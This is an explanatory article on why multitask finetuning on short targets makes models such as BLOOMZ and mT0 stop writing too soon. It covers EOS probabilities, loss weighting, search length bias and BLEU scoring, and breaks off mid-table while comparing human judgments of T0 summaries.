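# Why finetuning language models on short targets makes them write too little

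## How a language model stops writing, and what multitask finetuning changes

Language models finetuned on many tasks with short answers tend to stop writing early, even when the task needs a long answer. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found this in BLOOMZ and mT0, two families of multilingual models whose finetuning data consisted mostly of single sentences. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) found that short answers have the same effect on newer models. After finetuning three small chat models on factual answers of about 30 tokens each, it reported that the median response to a set of general instructions fell from 190 words to 20.

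### Tokens and the end-of-sequence token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. BLOOM, the model BLOOMZ comes from, has a vocabulary of 250,680 entries and uses about 1.15 tokens per English word, according to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022). Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write, a program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The program may draw the token at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable one (greedy decoding).

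Nothing in this loop makes it stop, so developers add a special end-of-sequence (EOS) token to the vocabulary. It stands for no text, and when the program picks it, the output is complete. The EOS token gets its probability in the same way as every other token. Because the probabilities at each step add up to one, a higher probability for EOS leaves less for the tokens that would continue the text. Usually, no separate setting determines how long an answer should be. A program can impose an upper limit, but this cuts the text off even if it is in the middle of a sentence.

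The probability of the EOS token comes from training, as an experiment in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) shows. The original training recipe placed the EOS token between documents but left it out of the loss, the error measure that training reduces. The resulting model kept writing after correct answers, and the automatic scorer rejected those answers because of the extra text. The researchers then included the EOS token in the loss without changing the data, architecture or optimiser. Scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, rose for every kind of output constraint they examined, because the model had learned to stop rather than to reason better.

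Learning to stop can also make it harder for a model to write at length. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) compared networks trained to predict the EOS token with networks trained without it, forcing both to write to the correct length. On a bracket-closing task, the networks without EOS training generalised well to sequences ten times longer than any they had trained on. On SCAN, a harder test of generalising to longer outputs, they did 40% better than the networks with EOS training, whose internal states tracked position in the sequence more than the task required. Merely blocking the EOS token may therefore not undo all the effects of learning to stop.

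### From stopping probability to length

The stopping probability hₜ is the probability that the EOS token comes at step t, given that it has not come before. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the average probability of the EOS token after each text of t − 1 tokens that the model could have written, with each text weighted by its probability.

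An output has length n if it gets through the first n − 1 steps without an EOS token and then stops at step n. Counting the EOS token itself as part of the length, this gives:

P(length = n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ₋₁) × hₙ

The formula comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long machines run or patients live, where hₜ is called the hazard. Kobyzev, Ghaddar and Cui (2026), in *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models*, use it to predict output length in models that fill in many positions of a text in parallel. The formula is exact for a model that writes from left to right, but it is an approximation for these parallel models because it treats the EOS token's appearance at one position as independent of the others.

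The chance that an output runs past n tokens is the product of the first n survival terms, (1 − h₁) × … × (1 − hₙ). The mean length is the sum of these chances over all n, starting from n = 0, where the chance is 1.

In the simplest case, the stopping probability is h at every token. The chance of passing n tokens is then (1 − h)ⁿ, and the mean length is 1/h.

| Stopping probability per token | Mean length | Chance of passing 100 tokens | Chance of passing 500 tokens |
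|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 33 tokens | 5% | about 2 in 10 million |
| 0.01 | 100 tokens | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.002 | 500 tokens | 82% | 37% |

At h = 0.03, a typical output is about a sentence long, around 29 English words at BLOOM's rate, and almost none reach 500 tokens. At h = 0.002, more than a third do. The two stopping probabilities differ by less than three percentage points at each step. A measurement of how well a model predicts the next token could easily miss this difference, because its effect becomes large only when the probabilities of continuing are multiplied over hundreds of steps.

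Real stopping probabilities vary, from close to zero in the middle of a sentence to much higher after a full stop, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose that every sentence is 25 tokens long and that the model can only stop at the end of one. To match the table's chances of passing 500 tokens, it must stop at each sentence end with probability 0.53 for the top row and 0.05 for the bottom row. So the top row, which looks extreme, only requires a model that stops after any given sentence about half the time. Greedy decoding shortens the output further. At a probability of 0.53, EOS is the most probable token after the first sentence, so the output always ends there.

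In principle, a language model can also fail in the opposite way and never stop writing. Du and colleagues construct a network whose stopping probability is always above zero but shrinks so fast that about 30% of its outputs never end. They also prove that this cannot happen with a Transformer, the architecture of BLOOM, mT5 and the other models described below. A Transformer's internal values stay within fixed bounds however long the text grows, so the probability of the EOS token never falls below some positive minimum. Sampling from a Transformer's full distribution therefore ends with probability 1.

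### Finetuning on inputs and targets

A base model has been pretrained only on general text, and it continues whatever text it receives. If given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, since lists of questions also occur on the web. Finetuning trains the model further on pairs of an input and a target, which is the text the model should produce for that input.

In an example from Muennighoff and colleagues, the input is "Translate to English: Je t'aime." and the target is "I love you." At each position in the target, the model computes next-token probabilities from the input and the correct target tokens so far. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The loss covers only target tokens, so the model uses the French sentence as context but isn't trained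 to reproduce it. The target ends with the EOS token, so the model also learns to stop right after "you."

Many targets are shorter still. In the T5 family of models, from which mT0 descends, the target for a classification task is the text of the label, such as "positive" for a favourable review. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) note in *mT5* that the output in such a task is typically two tokens long: the label and the EOS token, which is the signal to stop.

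In one experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues added a task with much longer targets, writing an entire news article from its title. Such a target might have several hundred tokens before the EOS token. Because every target has one EOS token regardless of its length, finetuning on a collection of short targets raises the probability of stopping.

Long targets can make a model write too much. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) recounts a 2024 finding by Yue and colleagues that models that describe images, after finetuning on long captions, often failed to stop once they had covered everything in the picture. Finetuning itself therefore does not favour brevity, and its effect on output length seems to depend on the length of the targets.

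### From FLAN and T0 to BLOOMZ and mT0

Multitask finetuning applies this procedure to many tasks at once, each written as an instruction with a target. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, could do a new task fairly well from a few worked examples in its input, but often did much worse with an instruction alone, which researchers call the zero-shot setting. They wanted multitask finetuning to close this gap, and were not trying to change how much models write.

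Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, finetuned a Google model of 137 billion parameters on 62 datasets, with ten hand-written instruction templates for each. They grouped the datasets by type of task and kept whole groups out of the training, so that a model tested on translation had seen no translation tasks during finetuning. The finetuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3's zero-shot scores on 20 of 25 datasets. Adding more groups to the training kept improving the scores on unseen ones. Finetuning helped little on tasks that already looked like ordinary text continuation, and it made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks.

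A month later, an open research collaboration called BigScience introduced T0 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021). They built T0 on a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, and it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 unseen datasets at about a sixteenth of the size. They gathered prompts for its training data through an open call. The resulting collection, the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), held 2,073 prompts for 177 English datasets at the time of the paper.

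A P3 prompt consists of two templates, one for the input and one for the target. For a dataset on logical entailment, the input template might read "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", and the target template fills in "yes", "maybe" or "no". Templates turned years of benchmark data into instructions with little effort, but the targets kept the format of the benchmarks, many of which tested classification or question answering and had labels or short phrases as answers. Targets for both FLAN and T0 were also capped at 256 tokens during finetuning, so neither model was finetuned on any longer target text.

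BigScience then applied the recipe to other languages, using two base models. The first was its own model, BLOOM, which it trained on 366 billion tokens of text in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. The largest version has 176 billion parameters. BLOOM is a decoder-only model, meaning that one network reads the input and continues it. The second was mT5, which Google had trained on text in 101 languages. It is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part reads the input and another writes the output.

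Muennighoff and colleagues extended P3 to xP3 for finetuning. Le Scao and colleagues put xP3 at 83 datasets, 46 languages and 16 tasks. About 39% of the data is English. The additions include translation and coding, which both have room for longer targets. BLOOM finetuned on xP3 is BLOOMZ, and mT5 finetuned on xP3 is mT0. Only BLOOM can be properly compared before and after finetuning, because mT5 was pretrained to fill gaps in text, which left it unsuited to testing without finetuning.

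*The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) shows that the collections grew quickly. The example counts are estimates from that paper's overview.

| Finetuned model | Base model | Parameters | Collection | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN (2021) | LaMDA-PT | 137 billion | Flan 2021 | 4.4 million |
| T0 (2021) | T5, adapted to continue text | 3 and 11 billion | P3 | 12 million |
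| BLOOMZ (2022) | BLOOM | 560 million to 176 billion | xP3 | 81 million |
| mT0 (2022) | mT5 | 300 million to 13 billion | xP3 | 81 million |

The method worked by the measure its developers cared about, performance on unseen tasks. BLOOM without finetuning scored close to chance on such tasks. BLOOMZ reached 73% on XCOPA, where a model picks the more plausible of two sentences and guessing yields 50%. Finetuning on the English-only P3 improved results in other languages too. Wei and colleagues had found that the method harmed small models, but Muennighoff and colleagues found gains even at 560 million parameters, which suggests that the earlier result depended on the particular model or data.

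The main results for T0 and BLOOMZ on unseen tasks come from rank classification, in which the researchers compute the probability the model gives each offered answer and count the most probable one as its choice. Because the model writes nothing, the test cannot detect early stopping, and a model's score could keep improving while its written answers got shorter.

Shi and colleagues found very different results on the two kinds of test, although they finetuned on new facts from one field at a time and not on a mixture of tasks. On four benchmarks that require a written answer, scores fell by 35 points on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that they scored by the probability of each option, the average change was 0.4 points. One test prompt called for a letter to a friend, all in lowercase, with a request to go and vote. The model wrote 155 words before finetuning and only "Please go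 and vote in the upcoming election." afterwards.

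## How short targets raise the chance of stopping early

Muennighoff and colleagues traced BLOOMZ's short answers to its finetuning data, xP3, in which most targets are single sentences. Each single-sentence target has an EOS label soon after the output starts, so training on these targets raises the probability of stopping at the end of a sentence. The model then also stops too early on prompts that need a long answer but do not state a length.

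Researchers have tested the effects of EOS labels and target length in controlled experiments, but mostly on models unlike BLOOMZ. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the length of BLOOMZ's outputs, not the probability of EOS at each step, so its higher probability of stopping at sentence ends is an inference.

### From EOS labels to a stopping probability

At each position in a target, the label is the token that should come next. A target of 10 tokens, including EOS, has nine labels for text and one for EOS. The label after the first full stop matters most for length. It is EOS in a single-sentence target and the first token of the next sentence in a longer one. In ordinary web text, another sentence mostly follows a full stop, so a base model usually predicts more text there.

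The loss turns the frequency of EOS labels into a probability. Suppose that EOS is the correct label in a share q of the training positions that look alike to the model, and that the model gives EOS a probability p in all of them. The part of the average loss that depends on p is:

−q × log p − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

The training loss is lowest when the model's probability of stopping at a given point equals the share of training targets that stop there. If nine in ten targets end after their first sentence, training pushes the probability of stopping there towards 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token, so it would end even the one in ten responses that should continue.

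Short targets raise the chance of stopping early only if the EOS token counts in the loss. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, the most common unwanted text from the model trained without loss on that token began with the marker for a new web document, so seeing where documents ended had not taught the model to end its own output.

A direct test in BLOOMZ would compare its EOS probability with BLOOM's after each full stop. *TD-DPO* (2026) took a similar measurement in clinical dialogue models. It gave each model a reference answer and recorded the EOS probability right after it and at each of the next 16 tokens as the model continued. The probability was consistently lower in a model also trained with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, than in one with ordinary finetuning only. Later training can therefore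 weaken a tendency to stop that a model learned in finetuning.

### How the BLOOMZ loss weights short targets

Targets in xP3 range from one token to hundreds. If every token had equal weight, a translation of 100 tokens would count a hundred times as much as a one-token answer to a multiple-choice question. Muennighoff and colleagues wanted short and long targets to count equally, so they divided each token's loss by the length of its target. For a target of n tokens:

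loss = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n

Here ℓₜ is the loss at position t. The EOS label has weight 1/n, which is 1/10 in a 10-token target and 1/500 in a 500-token target.

If 90% of a dataset's targets had 10 tokens and 10% had 500, including EOS, every 100 targets would contain 900 tokens in short targets and 5,000 in long ones. Of these 5,900 tokens, 100 would be EOS. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured from xP3.

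| | Equal weight for every token | Loss divided by target length |
|---|---|---|
| Share of loss weight on EOS labels | 1.7% | 9.0% |
| Share of loss weight on short targets | 15% | 90% |
| Best stopping probability after nine tokens, if inputs give no clue to length | 90% | 99.8% |

The last row follows from the same reasoning as p = q, but with weighted shares. After nine tokens, 90 targets end and 10 continue, so with equal weights the best stopping probability is 90%. With normalisation, the 90 EOS labels have a combined weight of 90 × 1/10 = 9, and the 10 labels for continuing have a combined weight of 10 × 1/500 = 0.02, so the best stopping probability is 9/9.02, or about 99.8%. Normalisation therefore reduces the chance of continuing from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 450 on the same data.

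So as well as balancing the tasks, the normalisation can make a model stop more often than its own training targets do. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid a similar weighting when they train a predictor of how many tokens remain in an output. Averaging the error within each output first would weight every token in inverse proportion to the output's final length. That length depends on text that comes later, and they point out that such weights change what the predictor learns to estimate.

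Normalisation causes no distortion when the prompt makes the target length clear. If a certain kind of prompt always has a 500-token target, all its labels have the same weight, so the best stopping probability doesn't change. Normalisation should therefore do the most harm with prompts that leave the length unclear. It only partly explains BLOOMZ's short outputs, because removing it roughly tripled the average output length in one translation test but still left the outputs far too short.

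### Tests of target length

Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, trained Transformers from scratch on targets from a narrow range of lengths. One model learned to copy strings of 11 to 15 symbols. It copied all new strings of that length correctly and 63% of shorter ones, but none of 16 to 20 symbols, although copying a longer string requires no new skill.

They then sorted English–Czech sentence pairs by the length of the Czech target and trained a separate translation model on each group. The models' output length followed the length of their training targets rather than that of the source sentence. Models trained on short targets wrote short translations, and the model trained on targets of 71 to 80 tokens wrote translations up to ten times too long when the correct translation had 10 tokens or fewer.

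Variš and Bojar also joined short sentence pairs into training examples with targets of 51 to 60 tokens. Models trained on these did about as well on long test sentences as a model trained on real sentences of that length, except when the pieces had 10 tokens or fewer. Much of the failure on long sentences therefore came from the length of the training targets, not the complexity of the sentences. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) followed up with string operations in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* and found that models often coped with shorter sequences but had great trouble with longer ones. They suggest that a model learns both the operation and the typical length, and often sticks to the length when the two conflict.

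These are the clearest tests of whether short targets cause short outputs, but the conditions were extreme because the models had never trained on any other length. BLOOM was trained on long documents before finetuning, and xP3 includes some longer targets, notably for code, so the effect should be weaker in BLOOMZ.

Stopping may spread to new positions partly because all targets share a single EOS token. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, noticed that translation models gave EOS a surprisingly high probability as the first token, although no training target was empty. A model computes a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from the text so far, and scores each candidate token by comparing the hidden state with a list of numbers for that token. The list for EOS is the same at every position, so training that makes EOS probable in one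 place also tends to raise its probability elsewhere.

To test this, they gave targets of each length their own EOS token, 512 in all. In the German–English model, the average log-probability of stopping immediately fell from −9.4 to −30.7, or from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 20 trillion. In another experiment, they removed sentence pairs with unusual target lengths from the English–German data, which made a translation's length more predictable from its source. This also lowered the probability of an empty translation. Both results concern stopping before the first word, so they show that a tendency to stop can spread, but not how far it spreads across sentence ends in a large model.

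Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Padding*, tested what extra EOS labels do in a larger model, the 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model LLaDA. Diffusion language models start with a fixed number of blank positions and fill them in any order. During finetuning, developers commonly fill the unused positions after a short answer with EOS tokens, all of which count in the loss. The researchers finetuned LLaDA twice on the same half a million examples. In one version, they filled the unused positions with EOS tokens. In the other, they marked the end with a single EOS token and filled the rest with a repeating cycle of seven other tokens.

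With 1,024 positions available, the version with many EOS labels averaged 1.4 tokens per answer on competition maths problems and got 0.9% right. The other version averaged 286 tokens and got 34% right. Their scores on MMLU's multiple-choice questions were almost the same, at 64.8% and 65.3%. *BackPlay* (2026) reports that counting only the first 16 EOS tokens after each answer also resolved early stopping in LLaDA.

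The collapse is much more severe than in BLOOMZ, partly because of how these models write. LLaDA often fills the last positions first, and an EOS token there makes EOS more probable in the positions before it. When Kim and colleagues made the model fill 16 blocks from left to right, its maths answers grew to 305 tokens. Models that write from left to right also leave padding out of the loss. The experiment is good evidence that extra EOS labels raise the probability of EOS, but we can't use it to estimate the size of the effect in BLOOMZ.

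### What learning to stop does to hidden states

Experiments by Newman and colleagues suggest that EOS training may change more than a single probability. Most of the networks they compared with and without EOS training were LSTMs, an older design that updates one hidden state as it reads each token.

Networks trained without an end-of-sequence (EOS) token scored between 86% and 98% on choosing the right closing bracket in sequences ten times longer than those in training, while networks trained with it scored between 60% and 68%.

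SCAN, the harder test, requires a network to turn commands such as "walk left twice" into a series of actions. When the training outputs had at most 22 actions and the test outputs had more, the LSTM without EOS training got 61% of the test outputs exactly right, against 18% for the one with it. The gap was usually smaller for Transformers, and at one training length those with EOS training did slightly better.

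Newman and colleagues trained a Transformer with EOS labels on SCAN outputs of up to 36 actions. It got none of the longer test outputs right when it could stop freely, but all of them right when the researchers blocked EOS until the correct length. The model could therefore write the longer outputs but stopped too soon.

Plots of the hidden states in the bracket task showed clusters based on which brackets were still open. EOS training stretched these clusters into long shapes, which Newman and colleagues call length manifolds, with early positions at one end and late positions at the other. Beyond the longest training sequence, states piled up at the far end or left the clusters, and the network began to make mistakes. Newman and colleagues suggest that the network had to track position to predict EOS, and that its way of doing so failed at new lengths.

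On SCAN, the LSTM trained with EOS tokens had what the researchers call a length attractor. Once EOS became the most probable token, the hidden state stayed in the same region, even though they had blocked the EOS token. The LSTM then repeated its last action or added irrelevant ones.

The pattern was much less clear for German–English translation. Newman and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU, which measures the overlap of word sequences with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100 and penalises short outputs. On sentences longer than those in training, leaving out EOS labels changed the score by between −0.2 and +1.3 points, with no consistent benefit. They suspect that natural language contains subtler signs of length, which networks pick up even without EOS labels. Choosing the best stopping point for each sentence had a larger effect, raising the score of a Transformer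 trained with EOS on sentences of up to 15 tokens from 5.2 to 10.4.

These small networks are weak evidence of how BLOOMZ works internally, because they were trained from scratch and had never processed a position beyond their training length. BLOOM had processed long texts in pretraining, so its hidden states should not break down after a few dozen tokens. The finding more likely to apply to large models is that learning when to stop encourages a network to track length.

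### How large models represent remaining length

There is now good evidence that large models represent length. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. After the model had read the last token of the prompt, but before it had written anything, a probe could estimate the length of the answer. Across the natural-language datasets, the probe's error was between 57% and 88% of the error from always guessing the median length. For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, the probe was off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for guessing the median.

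The estimate also changed as the model wrote. In most combinations of model and dataset, a probe that used the current hidden state predicted the remaining length better than counting down from the first estimate. Probes trained on natural-language data beat the median guess in 29 of 44 tests on other datasets, so they had learned more than the typical length in one dataset.

Two other 2026 studies are consistent with this. *LARFT* (2026) found that the final length could be predicted from the hidden state at the first generated token, but only from about the tenth layer onwards. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models to predict length from the prompt. Larger predictors were more accurate, and those with 32 billion parameters had a relative error of 10% for maths and 17% for general instructions. This accuracy shows that the prompt contains information about length, but not that the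 writing model uses it.

Merzouk and colleagues came closer to a causal test by adding the probe's direction to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B at one layer as it wrote. Its answers averaged between 155 and 283 tokens, depending on the strength and sign of the addition, compared with 227 tokens without it. This shows that the direction can influence length, but not that the model normally relies on it. They did not check whether a random direction would have a similar effect.

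These findings suggest that short targets may shorten outputs by lowering the model's estimate of the whole answer's length, in addition to raising the EOS probability after a full stop. A lower estimate could also change the content, because the model may choose a different first sentence for a short answer. Probing a base model before and after finetuning on short targets could test whether the estimate falls, but Merzouk and colleagues studied only models that had already learned to follow instructions.

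### Prompts that do not state a length

A request to explain a law or summarise a report rarely specifies a length, so the model must infer one from the task and the input. If it was finetuned on xP3, most of the examples it learned from in finetuning had short targets. Shi, Kou and Zhou measured a drop from 190 words to 20, which is the most direct evidence that this tendency to write short outputs carries over to general instructions.

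Habits learned in finetuning do not always carry over so widely. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) finetuned two 7-billion-parameter base models on one kind of output at a time: Python code, maths solutions, poems, recipes or chess games. When given other instructions, most of the finetuned models wrote ordinary answers. The poetry model, for example, did not reply to everything with a poem. Only the chess model produced chess games for almost any request.

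The maths models' training solutions all ended with four hash signs and a number, and the models added this ending even to answers that otherwise had little to do with maths. The ending had spread further than the rest of the style. xP3's many tasks and templates may also help short answers spread, because fewer new prompts look completely unlike the training data. This is an inference, since Hewitt and colleagues used narrow datasets of at most 1,000 examples.

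Base models often need to learn to stop, so raising the probability of stopping can improve their answers. Short targets cause trouble because they teach a model to stop too soon. In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues used three hand-written rules to adjust the token probabilities of the base model Llama-2-7B, without changing the model itself. One rule slowly raised the score of EOS as the answer grew, another discouraged repetition, and the third changed the probabilities of 15 words. An automatic judge preferred the resulting answers to those of a properly finetuned model 24% of the time, compared with 2% for the unaltered base model. Without the EOS rule, the figure fell from 24% to 10%.

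### Length bias caused by the search

Machine translation has an older problem with short outputs, but its cause is different. Translation programs often use beam search, which looks for the most probable complete output by keeping a fixed number of the most probable partial outputs at each step. This favours short outputs because an output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and every additional token makes the product smaller.

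Shi, Xiao and Knight give an example from German–English translation. Their model assigned correct tokens an average log-probability of −0.51, so a good 20-token translation would have a total of about −10.2. The empty translation had a higher log-probability, −9.4, so a thorough search for the most probable translation would return the empty one. Random sampling would produce it only about once in 12,000 attempts.

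Label smoothing, a common training technique that keeps a model from becoming too confident, made this worse. Without it, the same 20-token translation would have totaled −8.0, higher than the empty one's −8.9. *The Devil is in the EOS* cites a further explanation from Kulikov and colleagues (2021), who found that training EOS like any other token gives short outputs too much probability.

In 2018, Murray and Chiang described overly short output as one of the main difficulties in neural translation. In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne searched exhaustively for an English–German model's most probable output for each sentence and found that it was empty for 52% of the sentences.

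Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, showed that the bias toward short outputs comes from the search. They trained translation models on source sentences cut to between 0% and 100% of their length, so the task ranged from writing freely to translating a full sentence. On full sentences, outputs became shorter as the beam search kept more candidates, and the bias was stronger when the model was given less of the source. When they instead drew 1,000 random samples for each sentence, the average length was close to that of the references at every setting.

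Large models have the same weakness. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) found that for 71% of 1,000 instructions, the base model LLaMA-7B's most probable output was empty. They argue that even a perfectly trained model can have this problem, because an open-ended request has so many good answers that each one is very improbable. A rare error that always takes the same form, such as an empty output, can then be more probable than any of them.

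Finetuning on full answers reduced this bias. The most probable output was empty for 16% of instructions in Alpaca and 8% in Guanaco, two finetuned versions of LLaMA. By contrast, BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM finetuned on short targets, wrote shorter outputs than BLOOM. The search can't explain this difference, because Muennighoff and colleagues sampled randomly from both models on a coding benchmark, and BLOOMZ still wrote shorter programs.

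## Translation and summarisation

During the finetuning of BLOOMZ and mT0, Muennighoff and colleagues tested the models at intervals on two groups of tasks. One group tested understanding, with tasks such as multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. The other was translation and summarisation, where the model has to write text of its own. Accuracy on the understanding tasks kept rising, but scores for translation and summarisation jumped at first and then fell, even though the finetuning data, xP3, contains both kinds of task.

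### Why the two groups of scores diverged

The early jump occurs because a little finetuning teaches BLOOM to do what the prompt asks and then stop. Before that, when the input contains no worked examples, BLOOM often writes in the wrong language or carries on after it has finished the translation.

The later fall didn't show up in the understanding scores because those came from rank classification, where the model only ranks complete answers and doesn't have to end one itself. Muennighoff and colleagues keep this ranking test separate in their published code from the tests in which the model writes. A higher stopping probability can lower scores only in the writing tests.

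The curves alone do not prove that length caused the fall. The two groups also differ in their tasks and scoring, and the scores could have fallen because the model got worse at translating. The released models' BLEU scores help a little. The researchers chose each model from the point partway through finetuning where it did best on the validation tasks, and tried several prompts per dataset.

| Model | French–English: median prompt | French–English: best prompt | Hindi–English: median prompt | Hindi–English: best prompt |
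|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT0, 13 billion parameters | 29.9 | 33.7 | 18.4 | 26.1 |
| BLOOMZ, 7.1 billion | 8.0 | 29.5 | 3.6 | 17.0 |
| BLOOMZ, 176 billion | 26.1 | 33.7 | 10.1 | 21.2 |

These test sets consist of single sentences from the news, so a model that stops after one sentence has usually written enough. With its best prompt, the smaller BLOOMZ scores within about four points of the larger one on French, so its low median score must be largely due to the prompts.

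Muennighoff and colleagues describe a problem with translation prompts that lack a final full stop. Given "Translate to English: Je t'aime", a BLOOMZ model may add more French before it starts translating. mT0 avoids this because it is an encoder-decoder model, which keeps input and output separate. This may be why its scores depend less on the prompt. A low BLOOMZ score on single sentences is therefore poor evidence of early stopping, which needs to be tested on longer texts.

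### How BLEU and ROUGE count length

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, combines a measure of overlap with a penalty for short outputs:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. A repeated word or sequence counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference.

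These shares measure precision, meaning how much of what the model wrote is right. They ignore what it left out, so an output that consisted of one correct phrase could get full marks. BP, the brevity penalty, prevents this. With r as the length of the reference and c as the length of the output, both in words:

BP = 1 if c is at least r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c is smaller

The program normally adds up lengths and matches over the whole test set before applying the formula, so one short translation does little harm if the others are long enough.

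ROUGE, which Lin introduced in 2004, is the usual measure for summaries. Lin designed it around recall, the share of the reference that the output covers. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. Recall needs no brevity penalty, because an output that leaves out half of the reference's words cannot score above 50%. However, adding text never lowers recall, so a model could raise its score by copying out the whole article. To prevent this, researchers often report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

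The two measures score short outputs very differently. The table shows the highest possible scores when every word and sequence in the output matches the reference.

| Output length as a share of the reference | BLEU | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 72 | 75 | 86 |
| 50% | 37 | 50 | 67 |
| 25% | 5 | 25 | 40 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10 | 18 |
| 6% | 0.00002 | 6 | 11 |

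As outputs get shorter, ROUGE recall falls in proportion to their length, while BLEU falls much faster. Below about 9% of the reference length, even a flawless output has a BLEU score that rounds to 0.00.

### The MultiEURLEX test

In a 2023 revision of their paper, Muennighoff and colleagues added a test with long translations. They used MultiEURLEX, a collection of European Union laws that Chalkidis and colleagues compiled in 2021 for research on classifying legal documents. It can also test translation because it has the same laws in several languages.

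The model was a BLOOM with 7.1 billion parameters, finetuned on 13 billion tokens with the standard recipe. It translated between English and French in both directions, with three prompts for each direction. The researchers took the median score across the prompts for each direction and averaged the two medians. The reference translations averaged 1,965 characters, or about 491 tokens.

The model's outputs averaged 122 characters, about the length of one sentence, and its BLEU score was 0.00.

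The brevity penalty is enough to explain that zero. With r = 1,965 and c = 122, the penalty is exp(1 − 16.1), or about 3 in 10 million. This calculation uses characters instead of words because the researchers reported lengths in characters. The substitution makes little difference if words average about the same length in the outputs and the references. The 122 is an average over prompts and directions, so some runs may have produced longer text, but even a flawless output of up to about 180 characters would score 0.00.

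The zero therefore doesn't show how well the model translates, because the score would be the same whether it translated the first sentence of each law perfectly or wrote nonsense. Reporting the precision part of BLEU separately would have distinguished the two cases. Forcing the model to write at least 768 tokens raised the score to 9.05, which is indirect evidence that it could translate more than it did. None of the researchers' changes to the finetuning raised the score above 0.06.

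The source text largely determines how long a translation should be, whereas a request for an explanation leaves the length open. A 500-token law needs a translation of roughly 500 tokens, but the model stopped after about a sentence, even with the whole law in its input. This is probably because much of xP3's translation data comes from collections of single sentences, such as Tatoeba, where a typical target is "Ah! Maintenant, je comprends." A model that has mostly translated single sentences can learn to write short translations without learning to match their length to the source. Variš and Bojar's translation models had the same problem, keeping to the length of their training targets whatever the length of the source.

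This result comes from one model and one kind of text, and the model had more finetuning than the released BLOOMZ models. But the shortfall is so large that none of these details is likely to explain it.

### Summaries from BLOOMZ and mT0

Summarisation is harder to judge, because the source text does not determine the right length. A reader might want a news article cut down to a headline, a sentence or a page.

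Muennighoff and colleagues tested summarisation on only one dataset, the Spanish part of the MLSUM news collection. The median prompt scored between 0.18 and 0.20 BLEU for every released model they tested, from 300 million to 176 billion parameters. These median scores hardly change even when the model is several hundred times larger, so they can't be measuring the quality of its summaries. With the best prompt, the scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.8.

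The summaries may still have been good despite these low scores, because two good summaries of the same article can share few phrases. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) found in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* that GPT-3's summaries of CNN articles scored only 3.8 BLEU, although readers in a separate test liked them best. The MLSUM results are therefore weak evidence about length in either direction. They also suggest that translation caused most of the fall in the combined scores during finetuning, since the summarisation scores were already too low to fall much.

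The summarisation data in xP3 also includes long targets. Some templates reverse the task, giving the title as the prompt and up to 7,000 characters of the article as the target. These templates train a model to write at length, but the targets for summarisation prompts are still the short summaries that came with the dataset.

### What readers thought of T0's summaries

The best evidence on how readers judge short summaries concerns T0, the English model whose recipe BLOOMZ and mT0 followed. Goyal and colleagues compared it with BRIO, which its developers had finetuned only on news summaries, and a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had finetuned to follow instructions. They used 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles from 2022.

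For CNN articles, the prompt specified three to four sentences for T0 and three for GPT-3. For BBC articles, it specified one sentence for both. Three people chose the best and worst summaries of each article, and the table gives the majority choices, which could include ties. The word counts are the average number of sentences multiplied by the average sentence length.

| | CNN: words | CNN: best | CNN: worst | BBC: words | BBC: best | BBC: worst |
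|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 40 | 8% | 67% | 20 | 30% | 29% |
| BRIO | 58 | 36% | 24% | 20 | 20% | 56% |
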